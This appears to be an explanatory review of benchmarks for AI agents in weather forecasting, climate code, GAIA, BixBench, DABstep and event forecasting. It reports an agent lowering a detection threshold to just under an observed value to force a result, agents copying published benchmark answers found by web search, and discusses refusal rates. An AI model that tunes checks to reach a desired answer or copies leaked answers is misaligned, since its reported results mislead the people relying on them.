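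### How an agent missed a storm

An agent can give a wrong answer even when its tools work. In a forecast for December 2003, GPT-5.2's Reflective agent took four turns and reported a storm in the Bering Sea instead of the one across the United States.

In the first turn, the agent ran a forecast in seven six-hour steps. At each step, it found the lowest sea-level pressure and the strongest surface wind anywhere on the globe. Its code would report a storm if the pressure was below 980 hectopascals and the wind was at least 25 metres per second, or if the wind reached 30 metres per second at any pressure. The strongest wind was about 21 metres per second, so the code reported no storm.

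The agent then relaxed the wind limit to 20.8 metres per second when the pressure was below 960 hectopascals. The new limit is just under the maximum wind speed it had already seen, which suggests it chose the number to get a detection. The code still detected nothing, because the strongest wind and the lowest pressure occurred at different times.

For its third attempt, the agent dropped the fixed limits and used the climatology tool. It compared the lowest pressure in the forecast with the 1st percentile for that location and finally flagged an extreme event. But when it looked for land with gale-force winds, it found only areas of ocean in the North Pacific, the Norwegian Sea and the Labrador Sea.

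The question was about countries, so a list of seas could not answer it. In the last turn, the agent therefore typed in some coordinates near the storm's path and looked them up with the geolocator. The results were Alaska and Kamchatka, so the agent answered with the United States and Russia.

Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the agent never revisits its first decision, which was to track only the lowest pressure on the globe. The southern storm had a much weaker pressure signal. A perfect forecasting model would probably not have corrected this mistake. The agent needed to list several weather systems and ask which of them threatened people, as a meteorologist would do early on.

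### Training an agent to write forecast discussions

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a later project by many of the same researchers, removed forecast error from one of the hard tasks by using a perfect forecaster throughout. It trained two open models to write forecast discussions for the continental United States. The agents could also plot and view weather maps, and they had a program that detects and tracks storms, which might have helped in the December 2003 case.

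The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. A language model compared each report with the official one from the National Weather Service. It gave one score for overall quality, based on six criteria, and another for agreement between individual claims, much like ZephyrusBench's discussion score. A report earned no credit unless the agent had successfully read both current and forecast data, a rule meant to keep the models from inventing plausible weather.

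The models trained on 2,608 reports from 1995 to 2018, and the test used 197 from 2019 and 2020. Three language models scored the test reports on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.347 to 0.423 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.506 to 0.558 for the larger Qwen3.8-27B.

Yu and colleagues also trained models on easy ZephyrusBench questions first and then on reports. After this training, 2.4% of the smaller model's code requests returned no valid result, compared with 21.5% for the version trained on reports alone. Yet its average score was only slightly higher, at 0.438. The larger model scored 0.571, just ahead of GPT-5.6-Luna at 0.556. The team trained each version only once, so these small score differences may not be reliable. They do suggest that fetching data more dependably is a fairly small part of writing a good forecast discussion.

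Perfect forecasts did not prevent serious errors. In one report, the larger model described the Southeast as stable and largely dry, although the official discussion warned of severe weather there. The model had the actual weather of the following days, so forecast error did not cause the discrepancy. The team treats the sentence as a consequential mistake by the model, although in principle the human forecasters could have been wrong instead.

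The scores also depend heavily on the judge. For the larger model's reports, the average agreement score was 0.312 with gpt-oss-120b as judge, 0.615 with Mistral-Small and 0.736 with Gemma. With a pass mark of 0.5, which ZephyrusBench uses, a typical report would fail with gpt-oss-120b and pass with the other two.

Three meteorologists each labeled 100 claims as supported by another report, refuted by it or neutral. Any two gave the same label to only 46% to 57% of the claims. The gpt-oss-120b judge agreed with individual meteorologists on 37% to 63%. Most disagreements were about whether a claim was neutral. Far fewer were between "supported" and "refuted". A low score on a written report is therefore weaker evidence of a bad forecast than a wrong number is of a failed lookup.

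### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

The agents in both projects write their own analysis code. On ZephyrusBench, the GPT-5.2 agents hit at least one runtime error on 6% to 8% of the questions and eventually got their code to run every time, but code that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing.

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an April 2026 preprint by Zhou, Qian and Leung, tested whether agents do better without writing analysis code. The researchers gave six language models seven tasks about rivers and the water cycle, with four attempts at each. In one condition, the models wrote a Python program from scratch. In the other, they could only choose from 24 modules that experts had already checked and specify how to connect them. If an attempt crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to fix it.

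| Outcome of 168 attempts | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Visibly wrong | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, first attempt | 137 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
| Modules, after fixes | 143 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Free code, first attempt | 9 | 27 | 21 | 111 |
| Free code, after fixes | 15 | 66 | 37 | 50 |

With modules, 82% of first attempts were correct, compared with 5% for free code. The fixes made free code look more successful than it was, because they got 61 crashed programs to run but only six of those gave the correct result. Another 39 gave plausible but wrong results. Mistakes such as a forgotten unit conversion don't produce an error message that could guide a fix.

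Comparing several models would not reliably catch these errors either, because the models often made the same ones. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the peaks they were supposed to find.

The modules also changed which tasks were hard. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used them to succeed in 83 of 84 first attempts, on tasks of 3 to 23 steps. For these models, the number of steps hardly mattered once each step was reliable. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, still crashed on every first attempt at the two longest tasks.

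ZephyrusBench's agents fall between the two conditions. They write free-form code, but the geolocator finds and weights the grid points in a region, a step that is easy to get wrong in code written from scratch. Without the geolocator, the score on easy tasks halves, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found.

Zhou and colleagues' 5% for free code still isn't comparable with the agents' 76% to 91% on easy weather questions. They counted an attempt as correct only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit. Since the references came from hand-built workflows, a model that used the same modules was much more likely to match exactly than one that made its own reasonable choices. In one attempt that they graded as plausible but wrong, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells that are partly ocean. Its regional averages were within 1% to 2% of the reference, close enough to pass a 5%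 tolerance.

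## GAIA's three levels of questions for general assistants

People wrote all 466 questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), and each has a fixed factual answer. The levels depend mainly on how many steps and tools a person needed. This makes low scores on hard questions easier to interpret than on ZephyrusBench, where the source of the reference answers changes between levels. In the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 failed every question at the hardest level, with or without tools. By June 2026, the top agent was correctly answering about 90% of the hidden test questions at that level.

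### Questions with one short answer

Mialon and colleagues at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT wrote some questions and gave them to paid annotators as examples. The annotators had to base each new question on a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia. The answer had to be a number or a few words that would not change over time and did not already appear in plain text on the internet. Most questions therefore require an agent to find and combine several pieces of information.

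Two other annotators then answered each question independently. If they disagreed with the original answer and had not made a mistake, the team repaired the question or dropped it. Of 623 draft questions, 68% were good as written, but only 47% of the Level 3 drafts were. The whole process took about two hours per question.

Because each GAIA question has a single agreed answer, a program can score the responses. It adjusts for format, then compares the agent's answer with the reference almost character by character, giving no partial credit. Guessing rarely helps, because the questions aren't multiple-choice and most have no obvious default answer.

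Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. The team based the levels on how many steps and tools the annotators used, but applied these limits loosely.

One published Level 1 question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator searched Google for "nih", opened nih.gov, searched there for "h pylori acne" and narrowed the results to clinical trials. The annotator then opened the matching trial, checked its dates, switched to the tabular view and scrolled down to "Actual Enrollment", which was 90. This took eight steps with one tool, which is more steps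 than the guideline for Level 1. An agent that queried the trial registry directly could skip several of them.

A sample Level 3 question starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, look up how long each member spent in space, and give the shortest time in minutes, leaving out anyone who never flew. If it identifies the wrong astronaut, it may get the wrong answer even if it does every later step correctly.

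A question that takes few steps can still be hard for a model. Puzzles often count as Level 1 because they need no tools, but GPT-4 struggled with them and failed one about the missing piece of a Rubik's cube.

### A tool gain of zero

Mialon and colleagues compared people to GPT-4, both on its own and with plugins (add-ons that let it browse the web, read files or run calculations).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
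|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Tool gain | 21.2 points | 7.1 points | 0 points |

GPT-4 scored zero on Level 3 both with and without plugins. This is a floor effect, so it doesn't show that tools become less useful as questions get harder. Level 3 questions depend on tools more than the others do. The plugins may have helped GPT-4 complete more of the steps, but GAIA gives no credit for that if the final answer is wrong.

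A score of zero also doesn't prove that a system can never succeed. A system that can answer 2% of such questions would still get all 75 wrong about 22% of the time.

The plugin scores were, if anything, generous, because the researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question, using their best guess about what it required. GAIA calls the scores an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable, automatically selected plugins.

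Better agent software soon raised Level 3 scores. In Hugging Face's *results public*, a record of early scores on the public part of GAIA, GPT-4 Turbo alone answered none of the 26 Level 3 questions correctly in November 2023. In January 2024, FRIDAY, an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, answered three correctly, or 11.5%.

### Why long chains of steps fail

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and all *n* steps have to be right, its chance of success is:

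*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 77% of five-step tasks but 21% of 30-step tasks. The steps in the longer tasks are no harder, but there are more chances to go wrong. To match the human score of 87% on 30-step tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so an error at one step is equally likely however the others went. In practice, errors tend to cluster. An agent that can't read images will fail at several steps of one task and none of another. At the extreme, an agent might get every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its average reliability per step would still be 95%, but it would succeed on 95% of tasks of any length.

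The calculation also leaves out error recovery. The table shows how much this matters for an agent that initially gets 95% of steps right.

| Share of mistakes fixed | Steps right in the end | 5-step tasks | 30-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% | 21% |
| Half | 97.5% | 88% | 47% |
| Four in five | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Fixing four in five mistakes adds 18 points on the short tasks and 53 on the long ones, so better error recovery should help most at Level 3.

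GPT-4 sometimes changed its approach when a search did not return the information it needed. One GAIA question asks for the colour of the object that hides James Bond and his companion at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 first searched for the "object color", read a result, and then searched for the colour of the parachute. It correctly answered orange and white.

More recent agents handle some kinds of faults well. *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of a Princeton University dashboard on agent reliability, rates 15 agents on how well they maintain accuracy when testers introduce faults. Fourteen scored at least 0.95, where 1 presumably means no loss of accuracy. But recovering from an obvious fault is easier than noticing a misread number, as Zhou and colleagues' tests with climate code also suggest.

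### Level 3 scores from 2023 to 2026

Later scores come from two separate sets of questions. According to *XferAgent* (2026), the public validation set has 53, 86 and 26 questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, and the test set, whose answers are private, has 93, 159 and 49. One Level 3 question therefore changes the Level 3 score by 3.8 points on the validation set and 2.0 on the test set.

The 2025 scores below are from *GAIA Benchmark*, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), on which Princeton researchers run different agents under the same conditions. The June 2026 scores are from Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the official ranking, and the August 2026 scores are from *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026).

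| Date | Agent | Questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | All | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Jan 2024 | FRIDAY, GPT-4 Turbo | Validation | 45.3% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| Dec 2024 | h2oGPTe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Validation | 67.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% |
| 2025 | HAL Generalist Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Validation | 67.9% | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai, several models | Test | 97.8% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
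| Aug 2026 | NIS-Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Validation | 84.9% | 83.7% | 65.4% |

The top agent's Level 3 score is probably 89.8%. Its developer reports 44 correct answers out of 49 in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), while the leaderboard's figure corresponds to 43. Only 44 is consistent with the overall score of 93.36% (281 out of 301) that both sources give.

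With that correction, the top agent's gap between Levels 1 and 3 is about 8 points, close to the 6.6 points for people. But the gap means little without the scores themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 on its own had a gap of only 9 points because it failed nearly everything at both levels.

Other recent agents still do much worse on Level 3 than on Level 1. NIS-Agent's gap is 19.5 points. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's agent, Leni, answered 44 of 53 Level 1 questions and 15 of 26 Level 3 questions correctly, a gap of about 25 points. With so few questions, the 95% interval for Leni's Level 3 score is wide, from 38.9% to 74.5%.

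The gap can also shrink because the easy level gets harder. An agent in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) scored 86.8% on Level 1 and 57.7% on Level 3 of the validation set. On a larger set of 378 tasks, called augmented GAIA, its Level 1 score dropped to 62.0%, while its Level 3 score was almost unchanged at 57.8%.

None of these recent results includes a text-only baseline, so they don't show how much tools now improve scores. If models without tools still score close to zero on Level 3, tools add close to 90 points to the top agent's score.

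### Better models and better software

*From Inertia to Objectivity* isolates the effect of the model by running the same agent software, NIS-Agent, with several models. Replacing GPT-4o with the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the number of correct answers from 43 to 45 out of 53 on Level 1, from 50 to 72 out of 86 on Level 2, and from 9 to 17 out of 26 on Level 3. This narrowed the accuracy gap between Levels 1 and 3 from 46.5 percentage points to 19.5.

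Software can have a similar effect. *OxyGent* (2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent version of the same system. On the test questions, the multi-agent version correctly answered one more of the 93 Level 1 questions and seven more of the 49 Level 3 questions, raising the Level 3 score from 10.2% to 24.5%. The step calculation predicts this pattern, since a more reliable agent gains most on long tasks.

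The Princeton results show that the choice of agent program can matter much more with one model than with another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests with two programs, the team's own HAL Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its highest reasoning setting, HAL Generalist Agent answered 15 of the 26 Level 3 questions and Open Deep Research answered six, at about the same cost. With o4-mini at its high setting, the counts were 12 and 11, and Open Deep Research did slightly better overall. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference for Claude is large at every level.

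Few comparisons like these cover the hardest questions so far. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of agent software across five models, leaves out Level 3. CustomGPT.ai, at the top of the official leaderboard, credits its software for its result, but it used recent models from several companies and reports no run of the same models in a simpler program, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

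### Published answers and faulty questions

The answers to the validation questions are public, so an agent with a search tool may find them. In *Agents search for answers and find them in this repository*, a user named eengad reported that an AI research assistant had found the answer to a Level 1 question on GAIA's own Hugging Face page. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for agents that search the web, because they can copy an answer instead of working it out.

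A maintainer closed eengad's report and pointed to a reply in another discussion. The maintainers' main remedy was to restrict access to the files, which Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* says is meant to stop bots from scraping the questions. It also asks users not to repost the questions where search engines can find them. Restricting access can't remove copies that already exist elsewhere. The team behind Leni searched its agent's records for visits to several known sources of GAIA questions, including course materials and another project's data file. Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard, calling it "no longer informative".

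Some scores also benefit from repeated attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with single-attempt scores. Leni's developer first reported 77.6% on the validation set, but the Level 1 part of that score came from the best of three runs. Counting one attempt per question lowered the overall score to 75.2%. Lemon Agent, another system on the official leaderboard, attempts each task three times, according to *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026).

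Faulty questions push scores in the other direction. By 2025, users on Hugging Face had posted at least five reports of wrong validation answers. *GAIA-Verified* (anivenu, 2026), a more systematic check from July 2026, found faults in 27 of the 165 validation questions (16.4%). Most involved web sources that had changed or disappeared, or wording that led to a different answer when read literally. The corrected set leaves out 18 of these questions and changes the answers to the other nine.

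An agent that answered every sound question correctly and missed all 27 faulty ones would score 83.6% on the original validation set. NIS-Agent scored 81.2% overall with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so faulty questions could account for most of its errors, although it probably missed some sound questions and matched some faulty answers.

The audit did not cover the test set. The top score there, 93.4%, would be hard to reach if the same share of questions were faulty, unless agents often matched the faulty answers. The test set may therefore have a smaller share of faulty questions, but outsiders can't easily check because the answers are private. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as web pages changed and answers leaked into training data, and suggested replacing broken questions every year.

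## BixBench and the analysis of biological data

BixBench tests biological data analysis. Unlike GAIA, it has its questions in both open and multiple-choice form, so researchers can measure how much guessing adds to an agent's score. At the launch in March 2025, the better of two agents answered 17% of the open questions correctly. In April 2026, an agent scored 98% on a corrected subset. Roughly half of the rise up to February 2026 came from better agents and the rest from changes to the questions.

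### From an expert's analysis to a question

FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for science, made BixBench with the start-up ScienceMachine. Bioinformatics experts contributed 53 finished analyses, according to *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025). Each one became a "capsule" with a hypothesis, the data, the expert's code and a short result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions from the analyses, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them. After a language model filtered out duplicates, 296 questions remained, three to eight per capsule. Most later tests use a version with 205 questions.

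*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question, which asks what percentage of the genes differentially expressed in one strain are also differentially expressed in another. A gene is differentially expressed if its activity differs significantly from that in a comparison group. The reference answer is the percentage from the expert's analysis, but it depends on choices that the question doesn't specify, such as the significance threshold.

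The agent gets the question and the data files, and works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its output. It can run Python, R and Bash. The agent software, FutureHouse's *Finch*, comes with the most common bioinformatics packages installed, so agents should seldom fail because a package is missing.

In the open format, a language model compares the agent's answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. In the multiple-choice format, the agent does its analysis without seeing the options. A second model then reads the notebook, the agent's answer and the options, and picks an option. If the agent's answer matches none of them, the agent can't go back and check its analysis.

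### Better than chance, but no better than a model without data

The launch announcement gives exact scores only for the open format. It describes both agents as marginally above random on multiple choice, and worse than random when they could also choose "insufficient information". Weidener and colleagues quote figures for the multiple-choice formats, crediting the BixBench paper.

| Format | GPT-4o | Claude | Random choice |
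|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 9% | 17% | Near 0% |
| Four options | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| Four options plus "insufficient information" | 21% | 25% | 20% |

The two accounts don't fully agree. A score of 40% is more than marginally above 25%, and neither agent is below 20% in the last row. The quoted figures may come from a later version of the questions. Either way, the claim that the agents did no better than chance is slightly too harsh for the format in which they had to answer.

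What the analysis added should be measured against answers given without any analysis, not against chance. Rodriques and colleagues found that the agents scored close to such a baseline. A later experiment in *CoRefine* (2026) fits this finding. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was given only the questions and four options, with no data or notebook, and scored 38.5% when the researchers combined 32 attempts per question. Random guessing would almost never do that well on 205 questions, so some of the correct options must be recognizable from general knowledge or from the way the options look. The Claude agent scored 40%, so its gain from tools would be only 1.5 points against this baseline, although the comparison is rough because the models differ and the question sets may too.

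An agent can run a whole analysis and still score about as well as if it had guessed. Suppose the correct overlap between the two strains is 42%, and the other options are 18%, 31% and 64%. The agent does most of the work correctly but forgets to correct for false positives, which is necessary when testing thousands of genes. It gets 55%, which is not among the options. The second model might then pick 64% because it is the closest, or 42% because it sounds plausible, so whether the agent gets the point is mostly luck.

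A simple formula shows how much luck could add. If the agent computes the right answer to a share *a* of the questions, and the second model picks blindly among four options for the rest, the expected score is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) / 4

The table applies this to the two launch agents and to Deep Research, the agent that Weidener and colleagues built.

| Agent | Open score | Expected with four options | Reported with four options |
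|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 31.8% | 33% |
| Claude | 17% | 37.8% | 40% |
| Deep Research | 48.8% | 61.6% | 64.4% |

The reported scores are only 1 to 3 points above the expected ones, so most of what these agents gained from the multiple-choice format seems to come from guessing, including about 23 of GPT-4o's 33 points. Their guesses also seem to have been worse than Qwen's, perhaps because a wrong number makes the second model less likely to choose an otherwise plausible option.

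### What the option to decline does to a score

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with four options each. Its analysis gives the answer to 20 of them and doesn't help with the other 80. The last column subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer.

| What it does with the 80 | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on all | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 20% |
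| Declines half | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 20% |
| Declines all | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

The agent has the same knowledge in every row, but its score halves if it declines whenever it is unsure, falling below the 25% that a system would get by guessing at random among the four real options. With the penalty, the agent scores 20% in every case and the guessing system scores zero. BixBench has no such penalty, so a score below chance in the format with an opt-out can result from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

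When *CoRefine* added "insufficient information" to the options, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 38.5% to 3.4% because the model declined to answer in 89.5% of its attempts. The paper calls this over-refusal, but the model had no data, so "insufficient information" accurately described its situation.

Voting can make the problem worse. Rodriques and colleagues ran each analysis ten times and took the most common answer. This did not improve the results, and it lowered them somewhat when agents could decline. If an agent declines in six runs and finds the right answer in four, a single run is correct 40% of the time, but the vote gets no credit because declining is the most common response.

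One remedy is to report how many questions a model attempts and how often those attempts succeed. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) does this for a literature search system on LAB-Bench, an older biology test. With the system's help, GPT-4o attempted 64.8% of the questions instead of 70.2%, and 54.0% of its attempts were right instead of 49.0%. Its overall accuracy barely moved, from 35.2% to 35.3%. By that measure the tool gain is 0.1 points, but wrong answers fell from about 35% of all questions to about 30%. (The runs with the search system used only the public four-fifths of the test, so the two sets of questions were not identical.)

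Excluding refusals from the score can also bias a comparison. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ranked last of four models on several tests when refusals counted as wrong, and first when they were excluded. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, while the other models were right on 94.3% to 96.0% of all questions. If the questions it refused were harder than average, this comparison favours it.

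### Better agents and repaired questions

By early 2026, agents did much better on the open questions, but the best still missed about half. This surprised Phylo, which makes the agent Biomni Lab, because its users found such agents helpful in daily work. Phylo examined the failures and reported its findings in *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026).

Some were real mistakes, such as agents mixing up genes whose activity had risen with genes whose activity had fallen. In other cases, the question was ambiguous. One question did not specify whether "benign" genetic variants included those labelled "likely benign". Some reference answers were wrong. One expert analysis had used DESeq2, a program that expects raw gene counts, on already normalized data.

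Phylo then made BixBench-Verified-50, a subset of 50 questions. It sampled questions from the full set, removed some faulty ones and corrected the wording or answers of others with help from domain experts. It kept questions with missing details if a competent expert should be able to supply them. Phylo ran the same four agents on both sets.

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
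| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 points |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 points |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 points |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 points |

Judging roughly from these scores, better agents and the switch to verified questions have contributed about equally to the progress since launch. On the full benchmark, Anthropic's models rose from 17% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 39.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 22.5 points that mostly reflects better agents. Switching to the verified questions added another 25.8 points. For OpenAI's models, the corresponding gains are 29.5 and 22.8 points.

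The second part probably overstates the effect of fixing faults. Phylo chose the questions after studying why agents failed, and dropping a hard but valid question raises scores just as dropping a broken one does. Phylo also sells the agent that gained the most. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same 50 questions before and after the corrections.

Faulty questions also make the differences between agents look smaller. Biomni Lab led the OpenAI agent by 13.7 points on the full set and by 27.4 on the verified one. A smaller gap on the full set would be expected if no agent could match the reference answers to many of the original questions. Each agent's score on the full set is between 54% and 63% of its verified score, so if the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, around 40% of the original questions would be unanswerable.

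Later results cast doubt on that estimate. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported BixBench scores of 75.1% for GPT-Rosalind, 73.2% for GPT-5.4 and 69.8% for GPT-5.2. In September, *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reported that its own system scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-Rosalind, or 82.4%, on the original 205 questions. Agents could hardly score that high in the open format if 40% of the questions were unanswerable.

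GPT-5.2's two scores, 38.5% from Phylo and 69.8% in April, suggest that the tests were not comparable. The agent software, question version or answer format may have differed. Format alone could explain a good part of the gap, since Deep Research scored 15.6 points higher with four options than with open answers. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* says it is very unclear which format people are reporting. The jump from 52% in February to 75% in April is therefore not good evidence of two months of progress.

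Scores on the verified set are now near the maximum. According to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, GPT-5.5 answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 44 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42. All three had "skills", packaged instructions for scientific work, but only GPT-5.5 had web access and a second set of skills. The other two failed mainly where they lacked outside resources such as pathway databases. The software around a model also affects its score. A GPT-5.4 agent in *Speak to a Protein* (2025) scored 78.5%, nearly 10 points below GPT-5.4 with skills. Web access also carries the risk that an agent will find the questions and the record of their corrections, both of which Phylo published online.

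GPT-5.5's one error is debatable. The question was about how essential a gene is to cancer cells, and in the data file a more negative number means the cells depend more on the gene. The agent correlated the raw numbers correctly, but the reference answer uses the opposite sign. Mirror Physics' agent, Axon, was marked wrong on two questions for the same reason. It also missed a question with a misleading data file, which treated bacteria as having two copies of each chromosome instead of one. After Mirror Physics clarified the wording of all three questions, Axon answered them correctly. Three questions are worth 6 percentage points on a 50-question test, which equals the gap between Axon's best score of 92% and GPT-5.5's 98%.

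### Telling the agent which method to use

Another way to deal with ambiguity is to specify the method in the task. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 tasks based on whole published studies. The instructions name the tools, parameters and filtering rules, because an agent that chose a valid alternative could otherwise get a low score. The agents must produce 138 result files, such as tables of gene activity. A file passes if it is close enough to the published one to preserve its main biological meaning. The team set the threshold for this with the help of expert reviews.

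The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%, so the work was hard even with clear instructions, at least at this scale, where an average attempt took 6.8 hours. Scores did not fall steadily with each additional step. On average, models passed 30% of the files that come directly from raw data, 44% of those one step later and 24% of those further along. Data size was a clearer obstacle, as the average score was 37% on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data but 10% on those with more than 100 GB.

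Agents also don't always use the method they are given. In the most common form of the main failure on *OmicsBench* (2026), a test with 662 subtasks, agents selected results by their own criterion instead of the stated one. On the original BixBench, such a mistake is often hard to distinguish from a reasonable choice that differed from the expert's.

### DABstep: easy and hard questions about the same files

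DABstep, from the payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, has 72 easy and 378 hard tasks. Both levels draw their answers from the same files, whereas on ZephyrusBench the source changes between levels. The files include a table of more than 100,000 anonymized payments, a file of fee rules and a manual. The tasks come from real questions inside Adyen (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, *DABstep*, 2025).

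An easy task might be to find which card network had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. The agent mainly has to find the right columns, group the payments and compare the averages. A hard task might be to work out how a merchant's fees would change if it switched to another business category. The agent has to learn from the manual how the fees work, find the rules that apply to each payment and recalculate the total.

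As on GAIA, each task has one short reference answer, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it almost exactly. In most of the launch tests, models could write and run Python for up to ten steps per task.

| Model at launch | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.8% | 5.0% |

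All of these models had tools, so the table doesn't show how much tools raise scores. A model without the files could guess the name of a card network but would be very unlikely to guess an exact fee. On hard tasks, the gain from tools is therefore probably close to the full score. That gain was small at launch because the agents failed, not because guessing worked.

The number of steps explains only part of the drop. In the paper's two illustrated examples, the easy task takes at least three steps and the hard one at least six. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, doubling them would lower o4-mini's score from 76% to about 58%, but it actually scored 14.6%. Egg and colleagues found that agents often started calculating before they had read the definitions in the manual. They usually applied a formula correctly when the manual stated it explicitly, but often missed rules that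 were only implied or that depended on one another. Some answers were wrong for simpler reasons, such as incorrect rounding.

The hard score is also less precise than 378 tasks would suggest. The team started with only 23 core questions and made about 16 versions of each by changing details such as the merchant or the month. An agent that missed every version of one question would lose about 4 points.

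Scores have since risen mostly on the hard tasks. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the agent DS-STAR at 87.5% on easy tasks and 45.2% on hard ones, respectively 11 and 31 points higher than o4-mini at launch. Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard* lists January 2026 scores of 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28.3% for GPT-5. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the current best is probably higher. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts requests to validate new results because a second version of the benchmark is coming.

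## Forecasting real events with and without search

Unlike a lookup question, a forecasting question has no answer yet when someone asks it, which limits how much tools can help even an agent that makes no mistakes. Before an election, an agent can search for the latest polls but can't look up the winner, so search can only improve its odds of being right. On FutureX, a benchmark of questions about the coming week, search helped little at the two easiest levels in 2025, clearly more at the third and little again at the fourth. Agents have since improved a great deal. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasters did about as well as a team of ten professionals.

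### The Brier score and the limit set by uncertainty

Forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no. The most common way to score it is the Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist G. W. Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

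Take a large set of events that each have a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time, for an average score of:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If each event has a 70% chance of happening and a benchmark counts only right answers, even a perfect forecaster can do no better than say "yes" every time and be right 70% of the time on average.

Someone who says 65% instead has an average score of:

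0.7 × 0.1225 + 0.3 × 0.4225 = 0.2125

That is only 0.0025 worse. Counting right answers would never separate the two forecasters, since both would say "yes" to every question. The Brier score can separate them, but only slowly. The perfect forecaster does better by 0.0325 when an event happens and worse by 0.0675 when it doesn't. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.0458, so their average over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.0458 / √*n*. For the expected gap of 0.0025 to equal two standard errors, the test needs

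*n* = (2 × 0.0458 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,340

independent questions. Several questions about the same election are not independent, so a real test would probably need more.

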